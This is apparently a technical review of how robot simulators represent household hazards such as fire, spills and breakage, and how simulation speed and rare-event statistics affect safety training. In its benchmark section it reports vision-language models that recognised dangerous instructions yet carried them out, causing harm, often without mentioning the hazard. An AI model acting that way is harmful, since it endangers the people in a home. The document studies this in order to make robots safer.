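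By default, the cutting rule takes effect when the blade presses with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. Breaking works similarly, with a threshold that developers can set for each object. BEHAVIOR's *Important Concepts* describes such transition rules as a way to cover interactions that NVIDIA's software does not support, including washing, drying and melting. According to BEHAVIOR's *Transition Rules*, a scene without anything to slice never runs the slicing rule, so the rules add little computation to scenes where they don't apply.

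Rules like these do not need a detailed physics engine. OmniGibson's predecessor, iGibson 2.0, could not simulate fluids or cloth because it ran on PyBullet, but iGibson's *Extended States and Logic States* already lists temperature and wetness as stored values. AI2-THOR's *Material Properties* describes an old version of that household simulator that used only three temperatures (hot, cold and room temperature) and made any object on a lit burner hot.

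A developer could therefore add heating, fire and breakage to a fast rigid-body simulator, which already computes the positions and contact forces that the rules need. At least one GPU-parallel simulator models temperature in more detail than OmniGibson does. Genesis World's *Temperature grid* describes a sensor that divides part of an object into cells and computes a separate temperature for each, including heat transferred by contact, radiation and convection. The sensor could represent a pan with a hot base and a cool handle.

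How long a rule takes to run still depends on how programmers write it. In OmniGibson's published speed tests, discussed below, state updates took about 4 milliseconds per step in a small apartment. MS-HAB, the GPU-parallel version of Habitat's tasks, produces a step every 0.24 milliseconds. It would lose most of its speed advantage if it updated one copy of the simulation at a time at OmniGibson's older speed. Batched code like OmniGibson's current heating rule avoids this slowdown.

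Soaking is harder to transfer. The counter is simple, but it needs water particles to count. In a simulator without fluids, a programmer could define a wet region under the tap and mark any cloth that enters it as soaked. This would be enough to teach a robot to wet a cloth before wiping, but the robot could not learn that carrying a full bucket too fast leaves a puddle, because no water could spill.

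### Which features take the time

Li and colleagues measured OmniGibson's speed on one consumer graphics card, with a single copy of the scene and a stationary robot. Each step simulated a sixtieth of a second and produced one small colour image. They then switched features off one after another.

| Features | Apartment, 81 objects (steps per second) | House, 621 objects (steps per second) |
|---|---|---|
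| All features | 24 | 11 |
| Without fluids and cloth | 58 | 26 |
| Also without state updates | 77 | 55 |
| Also without the robot | 90 | 60 |

At these speeds, a step in the apartment with every feature on takes about 42 milliseconds, including 24 for fluids and cloth, 4 for state updates and 2 for the robot. In the larger house, a step takes 91 milliseconds, including 52 for fluids and cloth and 20 for state updates. State updates take longer when there are more objects, and an earlier version of the heating code handled each heat source as a separate object.

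Some of the time attributed to fluids may come from enabling support for them, regardless of how much fluid is simulated. BEHAVIOR's *Speed Optimization* says that particles and fluids require a setting called GPU dynamics, which moves the physics onto the graphics card and slows the simulator. A single kitchen may not contain enough parallel work to use the GPU efficiently.

The same page lists other settings that reduce speed:

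- High-quality rendering, which is off by default, improves the images and can draw water as a smooth surface instead of separate particles.
- The viewer camera shows the whole scene to a person at the screen and serves no purpose during training.
- A high physics frequency means more physics substeps for each action.
- Assisted grasping, which helps the robot hold on to objects, is slower than physical grasping here because the simulator has to trace rays between gripper and object.

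Rendering can take longer than everything else combined when the developer does not need fluids. In the 2024 presentation, Li and colleagues gave speeds for an apartment with 61 objects. OmniGibson ran at 73 frames per second with object states and 78 without them, a difference of less than a millisecond per frame. When they also turned off rendering, the speed rose to 212. In a restaurant with 808 objects, the three speeds were 64, 68 and 416. Oddly, the larger scene ran faster than the smaller one without rendering, so these numbers are best treated as rough. Still, rendering took more than half the time in both scenes.

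The low speed affected how the developers trained their own robots. They trained their policies for 30,000 steps, and runs took between 3.75 and 7.5 hours. In the successful runs, each step was a whole action, such as picking up a bottle, rather than a single movement of the joints. To save more time, the simulator checked that the robot could reach the final position and then placed it there directly. A robot trained this way never sweeps its arm across the worktop, so it cannot knock over a jar or learn to avoid doing so.

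### How RLinf made it 25 times faster

In May 2026, the developers of RLinf, a software system for training robot policies, published *Accelerating the “ImageNet Moment” of Embodied AI*, a detailed account of where OmniGibson's time goes during training. Each step took an average of 1,028.7 milliseconds under the default settings and 41.2 milliseconds after three sets of changes.

They worked with a vision-language-action model that plans 32 actions at a time and processes new camera images only after the robot has carried them out. The model uses colour images and the positions of the robot's joints, but by default the simulator also produced depth images and images that label every object. It also maintained a display window for each robot camera that nobody was watching.

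The first change removed these displays and unused image types, and limited the number of processor threads each simulator started. This made training rollouts 4.8 times as fast. The second change stopped the simulator from producing images in the middle of a block of actions, which the model does not use. This made rollouts another 3.3 times as fast.

The third change let the model and the simulator run at the same time instead of in turn. The developers divided the environments into two groups, so that the model could plan for one group while the simulator moved the other. Because environments in the same process share a physics clock, RLinf splits the environments inside each process and adjusts the physics frequency so that simulated time does not run too fast. The overlap sped up the system by another factor of 1.6.

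| Configuration | Speed-up over the previous row | Milliseconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 1,028.7 |
| Unused displays and image types removed | 4.8 | about 214 |
| Images only when the model needs them | 3.3 | about 65 |
| Simulation and model overlapped | 1.6 | 41.2 |

The two middle times are calculated from the published speed-ups, so the first two changes account for about 98% of the time saved. Most of the default slowness during training therefore came from producing and handling images that the policy never used, along with some wasteful processor use. The developers fixed this without removing any physics.

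When the simulator skips images, it still computes the physics, the reward and whether the episode has ended at every step. It can also check for harm at every step, which is useful for safety training. The time saved depends on how often the policy needs an image. A robot that should notice a tipping jar quickly may need one every four actions instead of every 32, and the simulator would then have to render eight times as many.

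### What "per step" counts

RLinf reports time "per step" without defining a step, and its test ran 12 environments at once. One graphics card ran the model, and three others each ran two simulator processes with two environments per process. "Per step" could mean the time for all 12 environments to advance once, or that time divided by 12. The throughput differs by a factor of 12 between the two readings.

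Two details favour the joint reading. First, the account gives the model's time as 0.4 to 0.5 seconds per block of actions and converts this to 12 to 16 milliseconds per step. The conversion divides by 32, the number of actions in a block, but not by the number of environments. Second, each rollout has a fixed length of 2,048 steps. That is 64 blocks of 32, but it does not divide evenly among 12 environments, so it is probably the length of the rollout in each one.

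On this reading, total throughput rose from about 12 steps per second to about 291. A training run of 500 million steps, the length used in the CRAX safety benchmark, would take 16 months by default and about 20 days after the changes. If a step instead meant one step of one environment, the improvement would still be 25-fold, but throughput after the changes would be only 24 steps per second, and the same run would take about eight months.

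On the joint reading, each environment also advanced only about once a second by default. Li and colleagues had measured 24 steps per second with all features on and an older graphics card, but with only one environment and one small image. Extra images and competition between processes probably explain much of the difference.

### What remains slow

After the changes, the simulator alone takes 13.2 milliseconds per step, down from 473.4. If the new figure also covers all 12 environments, the simulator runs about 900 steps per second on three graphics cards. That is less than a quarter of MS-HAB's speed, even though MS-HAB renders images at every step and OmniGibson now renders only one step in 32.

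Memory also limits how many environments each graphics card can run. RLinf reduced the graphics memory for one simulator process from 11.5 to 8.2 GiB and the processor use per environment from 10 cores to 2.1. A 24 GiB card still has room for only two such processes, so each card in the test ran four environments. OmniGibson also needs cards that can render graphics, so developers cannot easily use the compute-only cards, such as NVIDIA's A100, that many data centres use.

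More overlapping would probably help only a little. Zeng, Hong and colleagues (2026) extended RLinf in *Rose* so that it automatically finds and fills smaller gaps in the graphics card's work. Training ran 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast as on existing systems, but they tested only simulators simpler than OmniGibson. They also found that overlapping can save very little time when the model and the simulator share a graphics card. With ManiSkill, running both at once made the simulation take 44% longer, and the total time was only 7% shorter than when running them in turn.

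Simulating fluids and cloth is the slowest part of OmniGibson that these methods do not speed up. RLinf does not report how much of the remaining time it takes, so its result does not show how fast a simulation of a kitchen with running water would run. The earlier measurements suggest that it would be much slower than a simulation of a dry kitchen. Better image handling would not change that, because the solver has to compute the water's motion whether or not any images are rendered.

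### Batching the soft physics

BEHAVIOR's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that OmniGibson may not be the fastest simulator and says its developers are working on large-scale parallel simulation. *CRESSim-Neo*, from August 2026, shows what they might gain. It presents a surgical simulator designed from the start to run many copies of a scene with soft tissue, fluids and threads on one GPU. The simulator uses position-based dynamics for everything, including rigid bodies, so the GPU can apply the same procedure to all of them.

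Total throughput on CRESSim-Neo's pole-balancing task kept rising until 8,192 copies ran together. On its task of pushing a soft object, throughput stopped rising at around 512 copies, when it reached 8,860 steps per second, or about 17 per copy. One copy of OmniGibson's apartment ran at 24 steps per second, and each of RLinf's 12 environments probably ran at about the same speed. The detailed simulators are thus similarly slow per copy, and CRESSim-Neo's total throughput is much higher because it runs hundreds of copies.

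This comparison favors CRESSim-Neo because its test scene contains only a pusher and one soft object, while OmniGibson's contains a furnished apartment. A full kitchen would take more memory and computing time per copy, so the graphics card would reach its limit with fewer copies. But the result shows that soft physics can benefit from batching, although the benefit ends at far fewer copies than for rigid bodies.

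Physics also takes up a larger share of training time in such scenes than in fast rigid-body training. For most of the heavier tasks in *CRESSim-Neo*, training ran at nearly the same speed as simulation alone, so the simulator took up most of the time. If a developer doubles the number of water particles in a scene like this, training may take almost twice as long.

One OmniGibson task, FluidPour, resembles a kitchen hazard. A robot tilts a container to pour liquid into another, and the simulator measures what fraction of the particles land in the target and what fraction spill. A developer could train a robot to pour boiling water carefully by penalizing the spilled fraction over a great many attempts.

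A running tap would be harder to simulate because adding particles during a run forces the simulator to rebuild or reload part of the scene. Developers can instead create the particles in advance and keep them disabled until the tap opens. But memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies, and every copy must then reserve enough for the largest flood it might have to simulate.

Rigid contact is also less accurate than in engines such as MuJoCo, and *CRESSim-Neo* says this can affect grasping. A robot might learn how firmly to hold a kettle's handle from unrealistic contact, even if the water is realistic enough for it to learn how far to tilt the kettle.

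## Which hazards a simulator can represent

OmniGibson's extra physics makes training slow, but leaving it out can remove a hazard from training altogether. If a fire breaks out with probability p in each simulated episode, the chance that the robot meets at least one fire in N episodes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each episode, a robot trained for 10,000 episodes will almost certainly encounter it. A simulator with no variable for heat can't produce hazards that depend on heat, however many episodes it runs, so making it faster does not help. This is the main argument for physical detail.

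If nothing in a simulator can burn, a robot is never penalised for starting a fire, whether or not its policy checks the burner before putting down a tissue box. If checking takes even one extra step, a policy that doesn't check may score slightly better, and training will then favour it.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) proves a related result, which it calls the curse of support shift. In its example, an agent in training always stays in a good state, but the deployed environment may move it to a bad one. The agent collects no data about the bad state, so nothing guarantees that it will act sensibly there. Its total shortfall against the best policy grows in proportion to the number of episodes. *ORVIT* (2025) calls the same problem an information deficit.

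The theorem applies to agents that gather all their data by acting in the training environment. A developer can avoid the problem by starting episodes in the bad state, for instance with the burner already lit, but only if the simulator can represent a lit burner.

### From 57 hazards to 17

LBJ-Bench, a benchmark by Chang and colleagues, gives a rough idea of how many household hazards a rigid-body simulator excludes. They first listed 57 hazard types from British guidance on dangers in housing, an international guide to child safety and home-insurance surveys, so the initial list did not depend on what a simulator could do. They kept 17 for the benchmark, which runs in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks whose objects are rigid and have no temperature, contents or damage.

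Some hazard types were dropped for two main reasons. A robot arm cannot cause some of them, such as storms, theft or subsidence, and a better simulator would not change that. LIBERO cannot represent others, including chemical burns, gas leaks, burning clothes and food stored at the wrong temperature. It cannot show dirt either, so the whole hygiene category was dropped.

The paper's appendix gives no exact count of the hazard types excluded for each reason, but it gives enough detail to set an upper limit on how many were excluded because of the simulator. Of the 40 excluded types, a few duplicated others, and another, liquid spilled on valuables or documents, is on hold because the researchers found no suitably licensed 3D models. That leaves at most 39, most of which were excluded because of the limits of a robot arm, according to the appendix. The simulator's limits therefore explain at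 most 19 of the 57 types.

Eleven of the 17 hazards that Chang and colleagues kept involve fire, heat or electricity, none of which LIBERO simulates. The team could include them because it checks for a dangerous arrangement of objects instead of the harm itself.

### Marking the danger without the flames

Every harm condition is built from a few simple checks, such as whether one object rests on another, whether two bodies touch, or whether the stove is on. A medicine bottle that comes to rest within 10 cm of a baby counts as a poisoning hazard. A screwdriver tip inside a socket counts as an electrical hazard, although no current flows.

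Such a condition stands in for the harm, like the rule about the tissue box on a lit burner. It answers the zero-probability argument because the learning algorithm needs a penalty, and the simulator can assign one without simulating a flame.

How much real harm this prevents depends on how well the stand-in matches the harm. If z means that the stand-in condition occurs, then

P(harm) = P(z) × P(harm | z) + P(not z) × P(harm | not z)

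Training lowers P(z), the probability that the robot triggers the rule. It does not target P(harm | not z), the risk that remains when the rule is not triggered, and may even raise it. For example, if the rule covers only the top of the burner, the robot might learn to leave the box right beside the flame. If the rule is often triggered without harm, the robot instead learns to avoid things that are safe.

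Three annotators judged that carrying out the instruction would be dangerous in all 364 hazardous combinations of scene and instruction, so these stand-ins probably produce few false alarms. The annotators also agreed with the automatic check on 98 of 100 sampled episodes. This second result is weaker evidence because they saw a description of the harm and only had to decide whether it had occurred. Neither test measures how much harm the rules miss.

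Even a simple rule can miss a hazard. LIBERO's standard test for "on" requires an object's reference point to be no more than 10 cm above the surface. A tall object's reference point can be higher than that, so the test would never have counted a bottle of olive oil standing on a lit burner as a hazard. Chang and colleagues had to rewrite it.

Stand-ins for hazards also depend on accurate dynamics. With the physics engine's default friction, a bottle lying on its side rolled 26 cm, and six scenes reached their harm condition while the robot did nothing. The researchers added rolling friction to prevent this.

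### Knowledge from outside the simulator

The zero-probability argument applies only if a robot learns about danger solely in the simulator, but a pretrained model may already contain the information that paper burns. Chang and colleagues tested twelve general-purpose vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text. The models controlled the robot by choosing actions such as "pick" and "place". When asked, ten of the twelve classified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky.

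The twelve models recognized dangers much better than they avoided them. Only two refused in more than 70% of hazardous episodes, and the twelve together caused harm in 37%. GPT-6 Luna rated 96% of the instructions as risky but then caused harm in 63% of episodes. In about half of all harmful episodes, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. A robot with general knowledge of a danger therefore still needs to be trained or tested in dangerous scenes.

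The researchers also fine-tuned three vision-language-action models on 540 demonstrations that contained no hazards. All three became more capable and caused more harm.

| Model | Safe control episodes completed, before → after | Hazardous episodes with harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% → 17% | 1% → 11% |
| π0 | 0% → 33% | 2% → 14% |
| π0.5 | 19% → 39% | 19% → 35% |

The models caused more harm mainly because they could now carry out more of the harmful instructions. Training without hazards had improved their skills but had not taught them when to stop. The researchers left the hazards out on purpose, not because of the simulator, but the result still fits the zero-probability argument.

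### What other benchmarks can check

CRAX, the fast benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, has five types of constraint. It computes each from positions, speeds or contacts, which any rigid-body simulator tracks. The kitchen examples in the last column are not from the benchmark.

| Constraint | Typical cost at each step | Possible use in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard zone | c × max(0, 1 − d/r), at distance d from the centre of a zone of radius r | Keep the gripper away from a flame |
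| Speed | w whenever the speed exceeds a limit | Carry hot soup slowly |
| Height | w × (h − h_max)/δ whenever height h exceeds h_max | Stay below a shelf of glasses |
| Contact | β for each forbidden contact | Do not touch a hot pan |
| Boundary | b whenever the robot leaves the permitted area | Keep out of a child's play area |

None of these costs depends on whether an appliance is on. A developer could add this dependence by multiplying the zone cost by 1 when the burner is lit and 0 when it is cold. With c = 1 and a radius of 20 cm, a box 5 cm from the centre of a lit burner would incur a cost of 0.75 per step, and the same box near a cold burner would incur a cost of 0.

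The developer must also decide which objects the rule covers. CRAX's Push task penalizes the robot for entering a hazard zone, but not for pushing the block through one. In a kitchen, a robot trained with this rule would learn to keep its arm out of the flame, but it could still push the tissue box into the flame.

Benchmarks based on the household simulator AI2-THOR rely more on object states. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) represents fire and water damage through deadlines. For example, a robot that turns on a tap may have to turn it off within three steps. Missing the deadline counts as a violation, so the simulator doesn't have to model rising water. Other rules require an object to be in a certain state before an action, such as a bowl being clean before the robot puts an apple in it.

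In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) define each of 41 causes of harm by an action, the types of object involved and the properties that make the action unsafe. For instance, wiping a stove burner is unsafe while the burner is hot. They edited such properties in existing AI2-THOR scenes to generate 732,370 combinations of action and scene, then selected 1,000. To test longer plans, they wrote a text-based simulator, partly because properties such as "wet" and "expired" were hard to represent otherwise.

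This method can cover almost any property that someone thinks to list, and it takes very little computation. But both benchmarks treat pouring as a single action, so a robot can learn from them not to pour water near a socket, but not how far to tilt the jug.

*IS-Bench* uses OmniGibson, so it can check some conditions that LIBERO cannot. For example, one rule requires the robot to let hot liquid cool before putting the container on a wooden or plastic surface, which is easy to check because the simulator stores the container's temperature. The benchmark checks each rule just before or after the risky step, so it detects a mistake even if the robot corrects it before the episode ends.

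*IS-Bench* uses only part of OmniGibson's physics. It excludes risks that were extremely rare or difficult to simulate, leaving 30 safety principles. It checks 21 of these in the simulator. For the other nine, a language model judges only whether the robot's planner mentioned the risk beforehand. The nine include spills on a wooden worktop, pots that boil over and water left on the floor, although OmniGibson can simulate water.

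The developers say such principles are hard to express as formal conditions. The robot also acts through 18 ready-made skills, such as wiping and pouring, so it has little control over how much it spills. Simulating a liquid therefore adds a usable hazard only if someone writes a test for it and the robot's movements can affect the outcome.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) meets both conditions in the same simulator. Its robots choose each movement themselves, and a program checks every step for spills, tipping and collisions. The robots broke a safety rule in 6 to 21% of the episodes in which they completed the task. Most researchers simulate less physics. Five of the six related manipulation benchmarks that the paper compares with its own simulate only rigid bodies.

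### Fires, floods and breakages

Some hazards grow while the robot is deciding what to do. In *HAZARD Challenge*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) simulate fires, floods and strong winds from which a robot must rescue objects. They found that detailed heat transfer required too much computation, so they use a temperature rule much like OmniGibson's. The main difference is that every object can warm its neighbours, not only objects marked as heat sources. Fire also spreads across a grid on the floor, and the longer a square burns, the more likely the fire is to reach a neighbouring square.

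The simulator represents a flood as a translucent surface that rises and moves through the room, and it applies buoyancy and drag to objects in the water. In the wind scenario, it pushes objects with a force proportional to the square of the wind speed, plus some random turbulence. These are simple force calculations on rigid objects, so a fast simulator could do them too. By default, the disasters do not affect the robot, so the robot would not learn to protect itself from them.

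In Zu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FireGround*, the robot can also fight the fire. Each burning object has an intensity I, which changes over a short time Δt as follows:

I_new = max(0, I + g × Δt − η × n × Δt)

A fire's intensity grows at rate g, and each of the n robots fighting it reduces the intensity at rate η. When the intensity passes a threshold, the fire spreads to nearby objects. Suppose g is 2 per second, η is 5 per second and the threshold is 60. An untouched fire will spread after 30 seconds, while one robot that arrives after 15 seconds will put it out in another 10 seconds. A robot could learn from this rule that responding late lets the fire spread, even though the simulator doesn't compute combustion.

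The rule can be only as accurate as its author's knowledge of fire. Under this rule, fighting a fire always makes it smaller, whatever is burning, so a robot trained with the rule would not learn that water makes burning oil flare up.

Breakage can also work without detailed physics. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give each object a health value that starts at 100 and falls as the object takes damage. For mechanical damage, the loss per step is

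Λ × max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0)

F₁ adds up the contact forces along the direction of the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and F₂ adds up the forces at right angles to it, as in squeezing. The weights α and β make it possible to represent an object, such as a paper cup, that tolerates a drop better than a squeeze. E is the load the object can bear without damage, and Λ sets how quickly damage accumulates beyond that load.

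This calculation needs only forces and motion, so it runs in both OmniGibson and a rigid-body simulator based on MuJoCo. Balaji and colleagues also define damage from heat and liquids, but could implement it only in OmniGibson because the other simulator tracks neither. The health value does not change how objects move. A robot can learn not to crush a glass, but a glass with no health left still behaves like an intact one and leaves no shards.

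### When a stand-in is enough

A stand-in works well when the danger is a recognisable arrangement that the robot only has to avoid or correct. Medicine within a child's reach, for example, is already a poisoning hazard, and simulating a child swallowing it would teach the robot nothing more about where to put the bottle. Such hazards can still be hard to avoid. In LBJ-Bench, the VLMs caused harm in 61% of poisoning episodes, more than in any other category.

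Some evidence also suggests that models can learn to find hazards from the arrangement of objects alone. In *HomeSafeBench*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) define five types of household hazard purely by where things are, such as paper next to a stove. They fine-tuned a small VLM on recorded inspections because running the simulator during training would have been too slow. In a home the model had not seen, its F1 score for finding hazards rose from 18.7% to 45.3%, compared with 34.7% for the best commercial model. F1 combines the share of reported hazards that are real with the share of real hazards reported. However, the model only had to report hazards, and the LBJ-Bench results show that recognising a danger and avoiding it are different skills.

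The arrangement of objects also has to be convincing. Yao and colleagues generated 3,042 hazards by matching objects to places, such as a glass on top of a fridge. A second model rejected 81% of them because they were hard to see or did not look dangerous.

The robot must also be able to notice when objects are arranged dangerously. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, describe a planner that pours water on a plant beside a power strip because the strip is no longer in view. When they restricted the robot to a single camera in *IS-Bench* tasks, giving it a memory of objects it had seen earlier raised the share of tasks it completed safely from 21% to 59%.

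Stand-ins such as speed limits become unreliable when the danger depends on how a material moves. A robot carrying hot soup can obey a speed limit and still spill a full pan by braking sharply, and it may carry a half-empty pan more slowly than it needs to. A developer could add acceleration limits that depend on how full the pan is, but to choose them, the developer would have to learn when soup spills from experiments with real soup or from a slower simulator.

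LBJ-Bench represents the water in a mug as 13 small spheres, and the simulator records contact if any of them touches the target. This can detect water poured onto a laptop, but it would not show a puddle spreading across the worktop towards a power strip, so a robot could not learn from the simulation how quickly to fetch a cloth.

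## How many steps a rare hazard needs, and how to need fewer

A robot may rarely encounter a lit hob, even in a simulator that models fire well. The number of encounters depends on how rare the hazard is, how fast the simulator runs, and whether the developer waits for the hazard or sets it up. Setting it up can cut the number of simulated steps by a factor of thousands, but it can also teach the robot that danger is more common than it is. Most experiments on this problem involve self-driving cars, because crashes are rare and researchers have built very fast driving simulators.

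### Counting encounters

Suppose the hazard occurs with probability p in each episode, independently of other episodes. Each episode adds p to the expected number of encounters, so N episodes give Np encounters on average. The chance of no encounter at all is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

For small p, the robot's chance of never meeting the hazard depends only on the product Np. The chance is 37% if Np is 1 and 5% if Np is 3. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least one encounter therefore needs about 3/p episodes.

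It takes more episodes to estimate how often something happens. The number of encounters has variance Np(1 − p), so the estimated rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

A hundred encounters give an error of about 10%, and ten thousand give about 1%. The formula also applies to accidents, which are rarer than hazards because the robot does not fail every time. If the hob is lit in one episode out of 10,000 and the robot starts a fire in a tenth of the episodes with a lit hob, a developer needs 10 million episodes to see 100 fires.

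A clean record is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. After N episodes without an accident, the developer can be 95% confident only that the accident rate is below about 3/N. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warned that ordinary testing detects rare catastrophic failures so inefficiently that it can create a false sense of safety.

### One day of simulation

Suppose a hazard has probability p = 1 in 10,000 per episode, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A simulator that runs 1 million steps per second produces 86.4 billion steps in a day, or 86.4 million episodes, and the robot meets the hazard about 8,600 times. At 24 steps per second, the speed of OmniGibson's apartment with every feature on, the simulator produces about 2,070 episodes in a day. The expected number of encounters is then 0.2, and there is an 81% chance that the robot doesn't meet the hazard at all that day.

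| Simulator | Steps per second | Episodes per day | Expected encounters | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGibson, one apartment | 24 | 2,070 | 0.2 | 81% |
| OmniGibson after RLinf's changes | 291 | 25,100 | 2.5 | 8% |
| MS-HAB | 4,109 | 355,000 | 36 | below 0.1% |
| Fast rigid-body simulator | 1 million | 86.4 million | 8,640 | below 0.1% |

The fastest speed comes from simulating a robot arm opening a drawer on eight GPUs, and the slowest from simulating a furnished apartment with fluids and cloth on one. Because the scenes are so different, simulating heat in the drawer task would not make it 40,000 times slower.

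If the developer starts half of the slow simulator's episodes with the hob already lit, the robot meets the hazard about 1,000 times in a day instead of 0.2 times. If the danger is also over within 50 steps, those episodes can end early. Spending half of the day's steps on these shorter episodes would then give about 20,700 encounters, more than the fast simulator produces by chance.

The developer could do the same in the fast simulator and get 43 million encounters from full-length episodes. But each additional encounter helps less. A thousand encounters already reduce the random error to about 3%, and beyond some point the simulator's inaccuracy matters more than the number of encounters.

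### When every step is slightly wrong

There is a limit to how far a simulator's inaccuracy can distort a hazard's probability. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the simulator's distribution over next states differs from the real one by at most ε in total variation, whatever the current state, then for a fixed policy and starting state, the hazard's probability over H steps differs between the simulator and reality by at most Hε.

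Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a slightly stronger version by tracking the overlap of the two distributions, meaning the probability they have in common. After one step, the overlap is at least 1 − ε. Each further step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it, so after H steps at least (1 − ε)^H remains. If the state includes a record of whether the hazard has occurred, it follows that

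|P_sim(hazard) − P_real(hazard)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

This guarantee is rarely useful for small p. With 1,000 steps and an error ε of one in 100,000 per step, the bound is 1%, a hundred times the hazard's probability in the example, so the real probability could be anywhere from zero to just over 1%. To guarantee that the simulated probability is within 10% of the real one, ε would have to be one in 100 million.

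The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case, in which every error affects the hazard. This happens when a simulator leaves the hazard out. Suppose a real pan has a one in 10 million chance of catching fire at each step, so about one episode in 10,000 includes a fire. A simulator without fire could match reality to within one in 10 million at every step and still give fire a probability of zero.

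Another problem is that physics engines usually predict a single next state instead of a range of possible ones. Jiang (2024) points out in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that small prediction errors in such models do not imply a small total variation. If the simulator puts a jar a tenth of a millimetre from where it really lands, the predicted and real outcomes do not overlap, so ε is 1, its largest possible value.

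Jiang suggests that such models can still work when the value of a state changes smoothly, which for a hazard means that a small shift in the jar's position changes the risk of harm only slightly. This assumption is reasonable in the middle of the worktop but not at its edge, where moving the jar a millimetre can make it fall. Small average errors therefore do not guarantee that the simulator gets accidents right, so a developer has to compare the simulated accident itself with real measurements.

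### How ordinary episodes hide the signal

Even when the hazard occurs, it may barely affect what the network learns. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace this to how neural networks learn. The learning algorithm averages contributions from many samples to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. If the contributions from ordinary samples average to zero, those samples add noise to the estimate without changing the expected direction.

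Let ρ be the share of samples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one in which every ordinary sample counts as zero, and prove that

variance of the usual average ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the filtered average

The proof assumes that the squared contributions have the same average in both kinds of sample. Liu and Feng consider this roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

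With ρ = 1 in 10,000, the usual average has at least 10,000 times the variance. If the developer combined all 86.4 million episodes of the fast day into one gradient estimate, and the dangerous episodes all pushed the parameters in about the same direction, the noise would be about as large as the signal. Filtering out the ordinary episodes would cut the noise to about 1% of the signal, which is again 1/√(Np). Filtering cannot reduce the noise further because it creates no new encounters, and on the slow day it would probably leave no episodes.

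In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested filtering on a simulated three-lane motorway. They trained a network to make a self-driving car crash by controlling the eight cars nearest to it. Every tenth of a second, each of the eight could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

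The researchers trained one version on all the data and another only on critical moments, when a crash might follow within about a second. This filter discarded 99.3% of all steps. The filtered version learned to cause crashes, while the other never improved. Filtering also brings cause and effect closer together. In one crash, a car cut in and made the self-driving car brake, and 28 steps later another car changed lanes into the self-driving car. The method removes the uninformative steps in between, which links the two events directly.

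Choosing what to keep is difficult. In a 2022 preprint of their article, Liu and Feng say that training on crashes alone may not work, because the car also needs to learn from near misses. For the kitchen robot, these would be episodes in which it holds the box over a lit burner and then moves it away.

Liu and Feng also note that the problem grows as a policy becomes safer, because failures become rarer. If the robot starts a fire in a tenth of its lit-hob episodes, the slow simulator's 1,000 arranged encounters produce about 100 fires a day. If it starts one in only a thousandth of them, they produce about one a day. Lighting the hob more often exposes the robot to the hazard more often, but failures still become rarer as the robot improves.

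### Starting in danger

Hazard seeding means starting some episodes in the dangerous situation or just before it. Most simulators can start from a chosen state, or need only simple changes to do so, according to *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). The developer can light a simulated burner with one command, but hazards that depend on movement are harder to set up because the developer must find positions and speeds that produce them. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) solves this for traffic by starting from the moment of collision and running the vehicles' movements backwards.

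Seeding can make the robot overcautious when it cannot tell whether the hazard is present. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for putting the box on the hob and loses 1,000 for a fire. If it can see whether the burner is lit, how often the developer lights the burner doesn't change the best action in either case. But if its camera cannot tell a hot glass hob from a cold one, the best action depends on how often the hob is hot. At the true rate of 1 in 10,000, the robot loses an average of 0.1 points per episode to fires, so using the hob is worthwhile. If half of the hobs in training are hot, the average loss is 500 points, and the robot learns never to use a hob.

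*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* studies this distortion and proposes a correction called SAMPLR. The method still selects the situations that the agent can learn most from, but it adjusts the training data to reflect how often chance events really occur. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with SAMPLR did better than policies trained with competing methods that lack the correction. A developer who doesn't use such a correction should at least test the robot on ordinary hobs, as Chang and colleagues did with their control scenes.

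Like a hand-written harm rule, seeding covers only the hazards that someone has thought of.

### Weighting the results

Importance sampling lets a developer make hazards common and still calculate results for the real world. The developer draws episodes x from an altered distribution q and multiplies each result f(x) by the ratio of the real probability P(x) to the altered one:

E_P[f(x)] = E_q[f(x) × P(x)/q(x)]

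The two sides are equal because q(x) cancels. If the hob is lit in half the episodes instead of 1 in 10,000, each lit-hob episode has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 and each cold-hob episode a weight of about 2. *FIRE* (2022), a method for moving computing services between servers that occasionally fail, builds weights of this form into its learning algorithm.

Suppose the robot starts 104 fires in the 1,037 lit-hob episodes that the slow simulator runs in a day. The weighted estimate is 0.0001 × 104/1,037, or about one fire per 100,000 ordinary episodes, with a random error of about 10%. Without seeding, the same simulator would need 13 years to reach that precision.

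The estimate's accuracy depends on the developer's figure for p. If real hobs are lit ten times as often as the developer assumes, the estimate is ten times too low, and no amount of simulation will reveal the mistake. The altered distribution must also include every situation that can lead to harm, because the estimate leaves out any hazard that the distribution never produces.

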